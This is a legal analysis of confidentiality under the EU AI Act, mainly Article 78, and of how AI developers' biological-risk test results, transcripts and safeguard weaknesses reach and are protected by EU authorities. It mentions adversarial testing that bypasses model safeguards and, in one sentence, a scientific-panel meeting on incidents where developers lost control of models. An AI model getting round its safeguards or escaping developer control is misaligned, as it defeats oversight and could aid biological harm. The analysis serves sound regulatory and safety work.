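# Confidentiality under the EU AI Act: who may see what AI developers report, and whether the rules suit findings about pathogens

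## What AI developers must send to EU authorities, and who receives it

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts take effect in stages. Most of its rules cover AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants, but one chapter covers the large models on which other companies build such products. That chapter requires the developers of the most capable models to give the European Commission, the EU's executive, information they would otherwise keep private: how they trained a model, how it did in safety tests, and what went wrong once people were using it.

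Some of this information concerns biology, because developers test whether a model could help someone obtain, make or enhance a harmful biological agent. A test result, transcript or incident record showing that it could is a *pathogen-relevant finding*. Regulators need such findings to judge whether the developer has the risk under control. The same findings could also help someone trying to acquire or develop a harmful agent, so it matters who may read them and how carefully those readers must protect them.

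### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Article 3 of the Act, archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), gives the full definition. The European Commission's *General FAQ* offers a rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (steps of computer arithmetic) and it can produce language, or images or video from text.

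A much smaller group of general-purpose AI models is classed as having *systemic risk*. Their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so their failures or misuse could affect health, security or society across the EU. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific panel. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in this category. The threshold in the Act was still 10^25 a year later.

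The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company in California is a provider if customers in the EU can reach its model by download, through a cloud service or inside another product. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless the model carries systemic risk.

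The Commission can receive information about a model before anyone outside the company has used it. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold for training compute, or of learning that it will cross it. In the same notice, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests.

### What leaves the company

The bulk of what follows consists of documentation, safety reports and notices of serious incidents.

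Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation up to date, apart from the open-source providers just mentioned. It covers the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy use, and also, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 53*, the testing process and "the results of its evaluation". The provider sends this documentation when an authority requests it. (Companies that build products on the model get a separate set, written for them, from which the provider may leave out its trade secrets.)

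Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *Article 55*, as reproduced by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists these duties but sets no format for reporting the results. The Code of Practice, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, provides one. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that signs it can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties.

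Signatories write two documents, as CSET explained that month. The first is a framework describing how the company manages risk in general, including how much risk it will accept. The second, the Model Report, covers a single model. In it, the company must justify its judgement that the remaining risks are acceptable and document how it reached that judgement. Signatories must address four risks, one of which is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The evidence comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), adversarial testing, and human uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Every Model Report should therefore include something about biological risk, even if the result is reassuring.

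The public sees little of this, because signatories need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions. CSET regretted that this keeps outside researchers from checking the companies' work. The complaint is fair for risk management in general but weaker for biological test material, since nobody should publish some of what those researchers would want to check.

Companies may choose not to sign the Code, and Meta said in July 2025 that it would not. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and to do so it would probably have to hand over much the same evidence.

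Providers of models with systemic risk must also track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, together with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company may have to write an incident notice in days, with less time for legal review than it has for its Model Report, and describing a corrective measure usually means describing the flaw it corrects.

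### Who receives it

The main recipient is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 3, a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. A Commission organisational chart shows an AI Safety unit in the Office alongside units for regulation and compliance, robotics, health and innovation policy. It is uncertain how many officials will handle safety material. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. More staff would improve supervision but also increase the number of people who could see safety material.

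The scientific panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. They can warn the Office of systemic risks, and they advise it on how to classify and test models. According to the European Commission, most work in universities, they serve renewable 24-month terms, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that none may be an employee or contractor of a provider during their term. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

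Appointed evaluators are outside experts who test a model on the Commission's behalf. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives it the power to appoint them, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the "procedural regulation", sets out the details. The Commission can choose evaluators from the scientific panel, from a standing list or through a procurement procedure. It can demand the same access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Other recipients mostly read what a provider has found, but an evaluator with this access can produce findings the provider does not have.

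Market surveillance authorities enforce the Act in the member states. They mainly oversee AI systems, since only the Commission enforces the rules on models, but they can get information about models in several ways. Article 53 lists national authorities, along with the AI Office, as recipients of technical documentation on request. According to the European Commission, the AI Office usually makes the request on their behalf. The national authorities may also receive incident notices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, acknowledges delays in setting up the system at the national level, so some of these authorities are new to the work.

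The AI Board brings together representatives of the member states and advises the Commission. At the Commission's request it gives opinions on any matter related to carrying out the Act, and it has a standing sub-group in which market surveillance authorities exchange information, according to the law firm CMS. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, but Article 92 does not set out how much of the file the Board's members should see.

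### When the duties and powers began

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. So did the confidentiality duty in Article 78, according to *The second wave of AI Act provisions enters into force*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The Commission took a cooperative approach for the following year. It could not yet fine anyone, and it promised to treat signatories of the Code who had not yet done everything as acting in good faith. Providers therefore had a duty to report, and officials had a duty of confidentiality, before much of the rest of the system was in place.

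These arrangements took effect over about ten weeks in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the scientific panel on 1 June. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July and postponed duties for high-risk AI systems. Lawfare noted during the negotiations that the proposed delays did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. On 2 August the Commission gained its enforcement powers over providers, including the power to fine them. The procedural regulation followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

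### The four layers of a finding

When a developer tests a model on biological questions and writes up the result, it helps to separate the write-up into four layers, because a hostile reader could use each one very differently.

The outermost layer is the bare conclusion about whether the model gives meaningful help. A hostile reader learns little from it beyond which model to try, and some developers publish such conclusions themselves. The next layer is the scores, which record how the model did on each test and how much it improved people's performance. A hostile reader can learn more from these, particularly when the testers break them down by task, because the breakdown indicates which kinds of work the model is good at.

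The test questions and transcripts are more sensitive. Good questions come from specialists and reveal what they think is difficult. A transcript includes the model's answers, and correct answers contain some of the help that the testers were checking for. The most sensitive material is the record of weaknesses in safeguards, which shows how testers got past the model's refusals and the company's filters and monitoring. Anyone with that record can ask the model their own questions and hardly needs the transcripts.

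The ranking is not strict. A description of a weakness loses most of its value once the developer repairs it, whereas a correct answer stays correct. But if the developer has released the model's weights, repairs don't reach the copies people have already downloaded.

The layers do not correspond exactly to the three kinds of material. Technical documentation includes scores. A Model Report needs the conclusion, the scores, and as much of the rest as the AI Office requires to believe them. Documentation of adversarial testing almost by definition includes transcripts and weaknesses. The AI Office may also question a provider about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access to a model. Yet a single confidentiality article applies to everything authorities obtain under Articles 53 and 55, from a model's energy consumption to a way around its filters.

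### Confidentiality and classification

A document can be protected by a duty of confidentiality or by classification. The duty of confidentiality requires anyone who obtains information through official work to take care of it and not disclose it improperly. Under classification, a public authority grades the document by the harm that disclosure would do, and the grade determines who may hold it and how they must store and send it. At the higher grades, only people who have passed a security check and need the document for their work may hold it.

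An official who receives a transcript from a biological test under a duty of confidentiality commits a breach if she leaks it, and her employer must protect the computer she reads it on. If the transcript carries a high security grade, the sender must establish that she has clearance before she can receive it. A duty of confidentiality often suffices for a trade secret, because the damage from a leak is mostly financial and a court can award compensation. If a safeguard weakness leaks, one malicious reader may be enough to cause harm, and punishing the official afterwards does not undo it. But classification is slow, requires secure equipment, and can shut out academic scientists without clearance, who may be the people best able to judge the finding.

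Article 78 is a duty of the first kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* lists classified information as one of several interests that the duty protects. The European Commission's *Recital 167*, which sets out the purpose of the duty, also lists it separately from trade secrets and from public and national security. Both texts refer here to information already classified under EU or national law, and a private company's test report will normally arrive without a classification.

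## What Article 78 requires

The first paragraph of Article 78 imposes the duty of confidentiality. The second limits what information authorities may request and requires them to protect what they receive and later delete it. The other three concern passing information on.

Article 78 applies from 2 August 2025 under Article 113(b). The Future of Life Institute's unofficial page gives 2 August 2026, probably because most of the Act applies from that date. The amendments of July 2026 did not change Article 78. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows heavy changes to the enforcement articles just before it but none to the article itself.

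### Who must keep the information confidential

Paragraph 1 names the Commission, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (organisations that check some high-risk products before they go on sale), as well as "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". That phrase covers a member of the scientific panel, an appointed evaluator, a national representative on the AI Board, and probably also the contractor who runs the evaluator's servers. The duty of confidentiality applies without a signed agreement.

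The duty covers whatever these people obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities". If an evaluator discovers while doing her job that a model gives useful help with enhancing a virus, she must keep that result confidential, even if the provider never reported it and does not know about it.

The same words leave the provider free to publish its own findings, such as biological test results, because it did not obtain them by applying the Act. The duty probably doesn't cover a testing firm that the provider hires before release either, so the provider has to require confidentiality by contract.

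Everyone bound by Article 78 must respect confidentiality "in accordance with Union or national law", so other laws determine much of what the duty requires. An official in Brussels follows the EU treaties and staff rules, while an official in a national ministry follows that country's secrecy law.

### What the duty protects

People who hold the information must protect five interests "in particular", so the list is open-ended. The first covers intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code.

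Much of a biological test file may not qualify as a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies only if it is not generally known or readily accessible, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (Söderlund, 2025, *High-risk AI transparency?*). A model's correct answer to a question about growing a virus might come from several published papers and be worth nothing to a competitor, but it could still save an attacker a lot of time.

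The relevant interest for such an answer is the third on the list, "public and national security interests". It applies regardless of who owns the information or how much it is worth. But the Act does not define the phrase, and Article 78 sets no specific rules for handling documents that fall under it.

The other three interests matter less often here. One is the effective implementation of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits. This would cover the AI Office's own test questions, since a company that saw them could train its model on the answers. Another is the protection of criminal and administrative proceedings, which could cover the chat logs of a user the police are investigating. The last is the protection of information already classified under EU or national law.

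Trade-secret protection also has an exception that the security interest lacks. It gives way in the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. Someone who gives a reporter a transcript to expose a company's misconduct could rely on that exception against a claim that the transcript was a trade secret. It would not obviously help her against the claim that she endangered public security. (Article 87 separately gives people who report breaches of the Act the protection of the EU's whistleblower directive.)

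According to Recital 167, the duty of confidentiality is meant to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" between national and EU authorities. That is a sensible reason if the worry is that one authority will be careless with another's case file or a company's secrets, but it doesn't suggest that anyone had in mind information an attacker could use directly.

### How the duty reaches general-purpose models

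Two clauses apply Article 78 to information from model developers. Article 53(7) covers information and documentation obtained under Article 53, including the technical documentation. Article 55(3) covers those obtained under Article 55, including adversarial test results, risk assessments, incident notices and descriptions of how the provider secures its model. Both clauses mention trade secrets but not public security.

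The confidentiality clause in Article 53(7) presumably covers only information that authorities obtain. Article 53 also requires providers to give documentation to companies that build on the model and to publish a summary of the training content. Read literally, the clause would cover these too, but a published summary can't be confidential.

Elsewhere the two clauses cover too little. The Commission can request further information under Article 91 and test a model under Article 92, and neither article has its own confidentiality clause. A signatory submits its Model Report under a voluntary code, so someone could dispute whether the AI Office obtained it "pursuant to" Article 55. These gaps matter little in practice, because Article 78(1) covers everything that officials and experts obtain in their tasks under the Act. The clauses mainly make clear that Article 78 applies to models. A provider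 might otherwise have doubted this, because the article is in a chapter on market surveillance, most of which concerns AI systems.

### What authorities may request

Under paragraph 2, authorities may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk from "AI systems" and for using the powers that the Act and the EU's market surveillance regulation give them.

This wording is awkward for models, because the Act treats "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" as separate terms. The more sensible reading is that the sentence gives two separate purposes. A request about a model then has to be strictly necessary for the exercise of the Commission's powers, and the limit protects model providers. A strict reader could conclude instead that the limit does not protect them, and that the Commission may request nothing about a model unless the data bears on some AI system. The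 second conclusion can't be right, since Article 91 expressly allows the Commission to request model documentation. The mismatch probably arose during drafting. Söderlund recounts that legislators created the category of general-purpose AI only during the last year of work on the Act.

Article 91 adds other conditions. In Osborne Clarke's copy, the Commission may request the documentation that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, plus any additional information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and specify what it wants. When it makes a request on behalf of the scientific panel, access must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. So if the AI Office demanded every transcript from a biological test, the provider could answer that the scores and a sample of transcripts would be enough. The provider would risk a fine,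 which the Commission can impose for failing to comply with a request.

The limit in paragraph 2 does not cover material that authorities receive without requesting it. Providers must send incident notices, and signatories of the Code have promised to send Model Reports. Paragraph 2 does not require providers to leave out a working method for getting past their filters, nor does it require authorities to return what they did not need to see.

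### How authorities must store and delete it

Paragraph 2 also requires authorities to put in place "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and to delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. These duties plainly cover documents about models, because the sentence imposing them does not mention AI systems.

Article 78 sets no technical standard. It does not require anyone to encrypt a file, keep it on a computer without an internet connection or record who has opened it. Whether protection is "adequate" presumably depends on the harm a leak would do, so a list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards would need more protection than most documents. This is reasonable for a law covering many kinds of information, but it means that somebody has to judge each file, and Article 78 does not assign that job to anyone.

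These duties also apply only to "authorities". Paragraph 1 requires a panel member or private evaluator to keep what she reads confidential, but she is not an authority, so paragraph 2 does not directly require her to secure her laptop or delete her copy. The Commission has to impose those requirements through its separate rules for experts or through a contract.

Deletion may take a while, because a provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice and the Commission will want to keep its evidence until the case ends. But the Commission could often delete technical documentation early and ask for it again later, because Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

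### Consultation, and the special rule for police documentation

Paragraph 3 covers information that national authorities exchange in confidence with each other or with the Commission. Before disclosing it, an authority must consult the national authority that supplied it and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system. After consulting them, the authority may disclose the information even if they object.

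Even this modest duty to consult applies only when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement, or migration and border control, and disclosure would jeopardise public and national security. The grammar favours applying these conditions to both consultations, but they could be read as limiting only consultation of the deployer. An authority would then always have to consult the national authority that supplied the information.

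The difference would matter if, say, the French authority sent the Commission a notice about a model that had helped someone work on a pathogen. The broader reading would require the Commission to consult the French authority before disclosing the notice, but the natural reading would not. Neither reading would require it to consult the model's provider. If the provider had sent the notice directly to the AI Office, there would be no national authority to consult.

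The second half of paragraph 3 is much stricter. It applies when police, immigration or asylum authorities are themselves the providers of one of these high-risk systems, for instance because a police force has developed its own facial recognition. The technical documentation must then stay on that authority's premises. The supervisory authority can demand immediate access or a copy, but only those of its staff who hold the appropriate security clearance may read either. (Since it can obtain a copy, the rule about premises is less absolute than it first appears.)

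No equivalent rule covers biological test results, because the special rule depends on who built the system, regardless of what the documents contain. A description of how a police force's facial recognition works must stay in a fixed location, and only people with security clearance may read it. Only the general duty in paragraph 1, which refers to security interests, covers a transcript in which a model helps to enhance a pathogen.

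The difference exists partly because police forces already have secure premises and governments are used to vetting people who handle their files. A company in California is not an EU public body, and some of the scientists best able to assess its findings have no clearance. General-purpose models were also added to the draft late, which may explain the rest. But the rule shows that legislators could write requirements for location and clearance into Article 78 when they thought the material needed them.

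### Exchanges between authorities, and warnings

Under paragraph 4, the first three paragraphs "shall not affect" the rights and obligations of the Commission, the member states and their authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. This preserves rights and obligations that exist elsewhere but creates none, so it limits the duty of confidentiality between authorities without cancelling it. An official who wants to pass on a biological finding still needs a legal basis.

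The Act allows confidential information to be shared in several situations. A national authority that cannot complete its investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for that information. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documentation on certain high-risk systems through market surveillance authorities. In both cases, the Act expressly requires the recipients to keep what they receive confidential under Article 78.

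The 2026 amendments added another way for information to reach national authorities. Article 75a lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors to help it supervise certain AI systems, including most systems that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. Their findings "shall be shared with the relevant competent authorities of the Member States". This could matter for biology, since a tester would use a chatbot to look for ways around a company's safeguards. The article limits use of the information to the purposes of the Act, but does not specify which authorities are relevant or whether they should all get the full details.

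Paragraph 4 does little to weaken the rule against making information public, but it leaves officials a lot of room to circulate information among themselves. It doesn't require them to check whether each recipient needs a document, or to remove the dangerous parts before sending it.

Warnings raise a harder problem because some must reach people who have no duty of confidentiality under the Act. A hospital network or the public may need to know that a model is unsafe. The Commission could usually warn them by naming the model and saying that it is unsafe, while withholding the transcripts and safeguard weaknesses. Paragraph 4 neither forbids nor requires this.

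The paragraph also preserves any duty to provide information under national criminal law. If prosecutors investigate a user who asked a model for help with a toxin, they may be able to demand records from the company or from an authority. Prosecutors are probably not "involved in the application" of the AI Act, so the confidentiality of those records would depend mostly on national criminal procedure.

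### Sharing with countries outside the EU

Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU. The exchange must be necessary and consistent with the relevant international and trade agreements, and a confidentiality arrangement with the other country must guarantee adequate protection. The provider does not have to agree, and paragraph 5 does not require anyone to tell it about the exchange.

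The paragraph also does not specify who decides whether protection is adequate. EU data protection law has a formal procedure for this, in which the Commission assesses another country's law and publishes a decision. Under Article 78, a member state could apparently conclude its own arrangement and assess for itself whether the protection is adequate.

It is unclear whether any arrangement for AI Act material exists. Paragraph 5 does not require the Commission or a member state to publish one, and the Act does not list any.

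An arrangement might also fail to cover the most useful partners. The paragraph refers to "regulatory authorities", but some of the government bodies with the most experience of testing models for biological risk are not regulators. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests frontier models but has no legal power to regulate them. The Commission could argue for reading the term broadly, since the institute's expertise is what makes an exchange valuable. A cautious lawyer would advise the Commission to find another legal basis or leave out the confidential material.

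### What follows a breach

A Commission official who leaked a transcript from a biological test would breach both Article 78 and Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. Article 339 imposes professional secrecy on members of the EU institutions, members of committees, officials and other staff, even after they leave their posts. It protects in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs.

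The EU's Staff Regulations prohibit officials from disclosing information they received through their work unless they have authorisation or the information is already public. Discipline ranges from a written warning to dismissal, possibly with a reduced pension. The Commission can also make an official pay for damage her serious misconduct causes the EU. National law governs criminal prosecution, and the Commission may first have to waive her immunity if the case concerns an official act. Outside experts are not officials, and the main sanction against them is dismissal from their role. Staff of national authorities are subject to their own country's law.

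A company harmed by the leak can sue the EU under Article 340 of the same treaty. It must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule intended to give it rights, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the two. One such claim succeeded in 1985, when the Court of Justice ordered compensation for Stanley Adams, who had informed on his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. Roche had identified him from documents the Commission gave it. The Court halved the award because Adams had been careless too.

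This remedy is poorly suited to findings about pathogens. A provider might be able to prove that it lost customers, but someone injured in an attack would have to prove that the attacker used the leaked document. A court might also hold that the reference to public security protects the population in general and gives no individual a right to compensation.

The Act itself provides no penalty for an official who breaches Article 78. Its fines are aimed at other people:

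| Provision | Who can be fined | Does it cover a leak by an official? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 99 | Companies and other operators of AI systems, and notified bodies | No, though it can reach a notified body that neglects its confidentiality procedures |
| Article 100 | EU institutions whose AI systems or practices break the rules | No |
| Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | No |

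The exception for notified bodies doesn't help here, because they certify products and have no role in supervising general-purpose models. The penalties are somewhat lopsided as a result. A provider that withholds a document the Commission has requested risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The consequences for an official who loses that document depend on staff rules that cover all information the EU holds.

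### Whether the article protects companies too much

The main criticism of Article 78 is that it keeps too much from regulators. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a practising lawyer in Malta, argues that a company can assert that something is a trade secret and the authority then has to fight for the right to see it. In the meantime, the company can redact documents or stall. Gauci contrasts this with the Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In his account, the Court held that a credit-scoring company could not use trade secrecy as a blanket reason for refusing to explain its decisions, and that a court or supervisory authority had to weigh the competing interests.

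Part of Gauci's argument rests on a misreading of Article 78. He attributes to it a statement it does not contain, that confidentiality must not hinder effective enforcement. The words "strictly necessary" limit what an authority may request, but he treats them as a condition that must be met before a company discloses anything. The article applies to those who receive information and gives providers no right to withhold it.

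Söderlund takes close to the opposite view, arguing that the AI Act puts into practice the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's proposal for "qualified transparency", in which a trusted body can examine everything about a system, including trade secrets, but must keep it confidential. Companies must hand over what the Act requires whatever legal protection they claim, and the Trade Secrets Directive allows for laws that require disclosure to authorities in the public interest. On this view, confidentiality makes such broad access acceptable. Söderlund is more cautious about how well this will work, because authorities can choose not to use their powers and may lack the money and specialists to understand what they see.

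Söderlund is right about what the text says, but Gauci has a practical point. A company can dispute whether a request is strictly necessary, and Article 78 sets no procedure or deadline for resolving the dispute. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a confidentiality claim, providing secure facilities where experts can examine sensitive material, and using independent assessors with appropriate clearance. He wants regulators to see more, but the facilities and clearances would also make it safer for them to see biological findings.

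Both authors are mainly concerned with commercial secrets, and one more reader bound to confidentiality does a company little harm. But each additional reader of a method for defeating a model's safeguards adds another way for it to leak. Legislators have acted on a similar worry before. Söderlund notes that the Commission's original proposal would have let notified bodies see the source code of high-risk systems, and that the final Act does not, arguably because companies doubted that those bodies would keep it safe. Notified bodies also owe the duty in Article 78, so the legislators evidently did not think that duty was enough to protect source code.

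## A safety report that contains biological test results

A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice promises to report to the AI Office on every model with systemic risk that it brings to market. The AI Office will probably receive most findings relevant to pathogens in these Model Reports, because signatories send them without waiting for a request and must attach samples of what the model wrote. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the contents of the reports in detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the expert groups that drafted the chapter.

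### When the report is due

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. The company can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and if it sends an interim report straight away. The interim report must justify the decision to release the model but need not include the test results. So the AI Office may have to take the company's word about biological risk for about three weeks while customers are already using the model.

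Before that, the AI Office receives the company's general risk framework. The company must finish it at least two weeks before release and provide it unredacted within five business days. For biological risk, the framework must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far.

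A company must also update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for releasing the model no longer holds, for instance because the model has new tools or a serious incident or near miss has occurred. For its most capable models, it must send a new version at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Each new version comes with a log of what changed and why. Over a few years the AI Office will collect a series of reports on each leading company, and the logs may show which safeguards failed and how the company responded.

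### What the company must report about biology

The chapter defines chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as the risk of enabling such attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to get started or by increasing the harm they could do. The definition covers everything from designing a weapon to using it.

The company starts by writing scenarios of how the harm might happen. It tests the model, works out the pathways by which the model could contribute to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate". The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. The report must describe the results of this analysis. Some of these results are sensitive even if the report includes no transcripts, because a good account of the pathways would describe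 the obstacles an attacker faces and which of them the model helps with.

The company must also report all test results that matter for understanding the risk. It has to describe the tasks and the scoring and, where possible, compare the model with human performance. Its testers must try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. Where appropriate, they use a version with few or no safeguards, because testing a model that refuses every question shows little about what it can do. The answers on file may therefore come from a version that doesn't refuse.

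For each relevant test, the company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company must also include any particular record of the model at work that contributes materially to understanding the risk.

The samples let the AI Office check the company's interpretation, and random selection stops the company from picking the most flattering ones or leaving out the most dangerous. A company that ran eight biological tests would send at least 40 samples, many of which might be wrong or harmless. The additional records are more worrying, because the ones that best explain a biological risk are likely to be those in which the model did well. Companies must also test whether their safeguards can be bypassed, so a random sample from one of those tests could contain a successful attempt.

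Samwald and colleagues want the detail in a report to be proportionate to the risk. That is sensible for supervision, but it means the AI Office will receive the fullest reports on the models whose details most need protecting.

### What the company may leave out

A company must send the AI Office its report without redactions, unless national security laws that apply to the company require them. It can't black out a passage because it contains a trade secret, or because its biologists think the passage is too dangerous to send. If an American company tested its model using information that the US government has classified, it would probably have to withhold those results. The AI Office could therefore miss the findings that a foreign government considers most dangerous, while receiving in full the findings just below that level.

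A smaller exception covers reports by outside testers and security reviewers. The company must include any such reports it has, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

The public version is much less detailed. Signatories need to publish a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They don't need to publish one at all if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

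| Part of the finding | AI Office's copy | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about the risk | Required, with a detailed justification | Required at a high level |
| Scores | Required where they help explain the risk | Optional |
| Test questions and transcripts | At least five random samples per relevant test | Optional |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | Required, as part of a description of every safeguard and its limits | The company removes anything that would make the safeguards less effective |

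The company may also remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. The wording does not clearly cover a model's correct answer to a question about a pathogen, which is not obviously commercial information or a weakness in a safeguard. This hardly matters in practice, because the company does not have to publish the answer.

### What companies have published about biology

Some developers have long published system cards, public reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's system cards of June and September 2026 use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known weapons and an upper one for novel weapons. In the June card, which covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the upper threshold.

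OpenAI has treated its leading models as "High" in biological and chemical capability since July 2025. It took this precaution because it was not confident enough to rule out that a model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it did not have definitive evidence of this.

There is less evidence about what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help. In the only randomised trial published so far, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the others, a difference of about one person. The result counts against a large benefit for novices at that time, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate one. It also did not test trained biologists or the models of 2026, which are considerably more capable.

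An attacker gets little practical help from any of this. But the Model Report on the same model would have to contain the samples behind the company's conclusion, and those could be much more useful to him.

### Technical documentation

The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) includes a standard form for the technical documentation that providers supply on request. All requests go through the AI Office, and each may cover only the items on the form that are strictly necessary at the time.

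Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories with the most capable models keep further documents for the AI Office, including detailed descriptions of their tests, the results, and their safeguards. They must keep these documents for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The chapter does not require them to include samples of the model's answers, so an official could often learn from the documents how a model did on biological tests without receiving a transcript.

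### Formal requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission request more than the documents that providers must keep. It could request every transcript from a biological test, if it can show that it needs them all.

The European Commission's *Article 91* lets the AI Office begin with a structured dialogue. That would be a good time for a company to propose showing officials the transcripts on its own premises, or sending the scores first. If the Commission then makes a formal request, it must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, so an outside law firm might also handle the transcripts.

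The Commission used this power within weeks of gaining it. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission confirmed this on 1 September. The requests concerned copyright and the safety and security of models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reported that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not name the companies, saying these were simple requests for information. A later report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, some of them from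 Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One dealt with safety, security, testing by outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Regnier's figure covered both subjects together. It would therefore be a mistake to expect the Commission to receive more than 30 sets of biological test results.

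Mondaq's account has at least one problem, since it dates the requests to 29 August, three days after Borak reported them. But it is probably right that fewer companies received the safety questions. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk. The number may have grown since then, because training runs have become larger and the threshold has stayed the same.

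The Commission has not published its questions, so it is unclear whether any concerned biology. They followed a summer of hacking incidents, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, with biological weapons a more serious possibility for the future. Still, if a company answered a question about outside evaluators by attaching their complete reports, it could have sent biological results too.

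### A company that has not signed

A company that refuses to sign the chapter must still assess biological risk. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the Commission's position that providers of the most advanced models must address chemical and biological risks. The Commission makes no exception for non-signatories.

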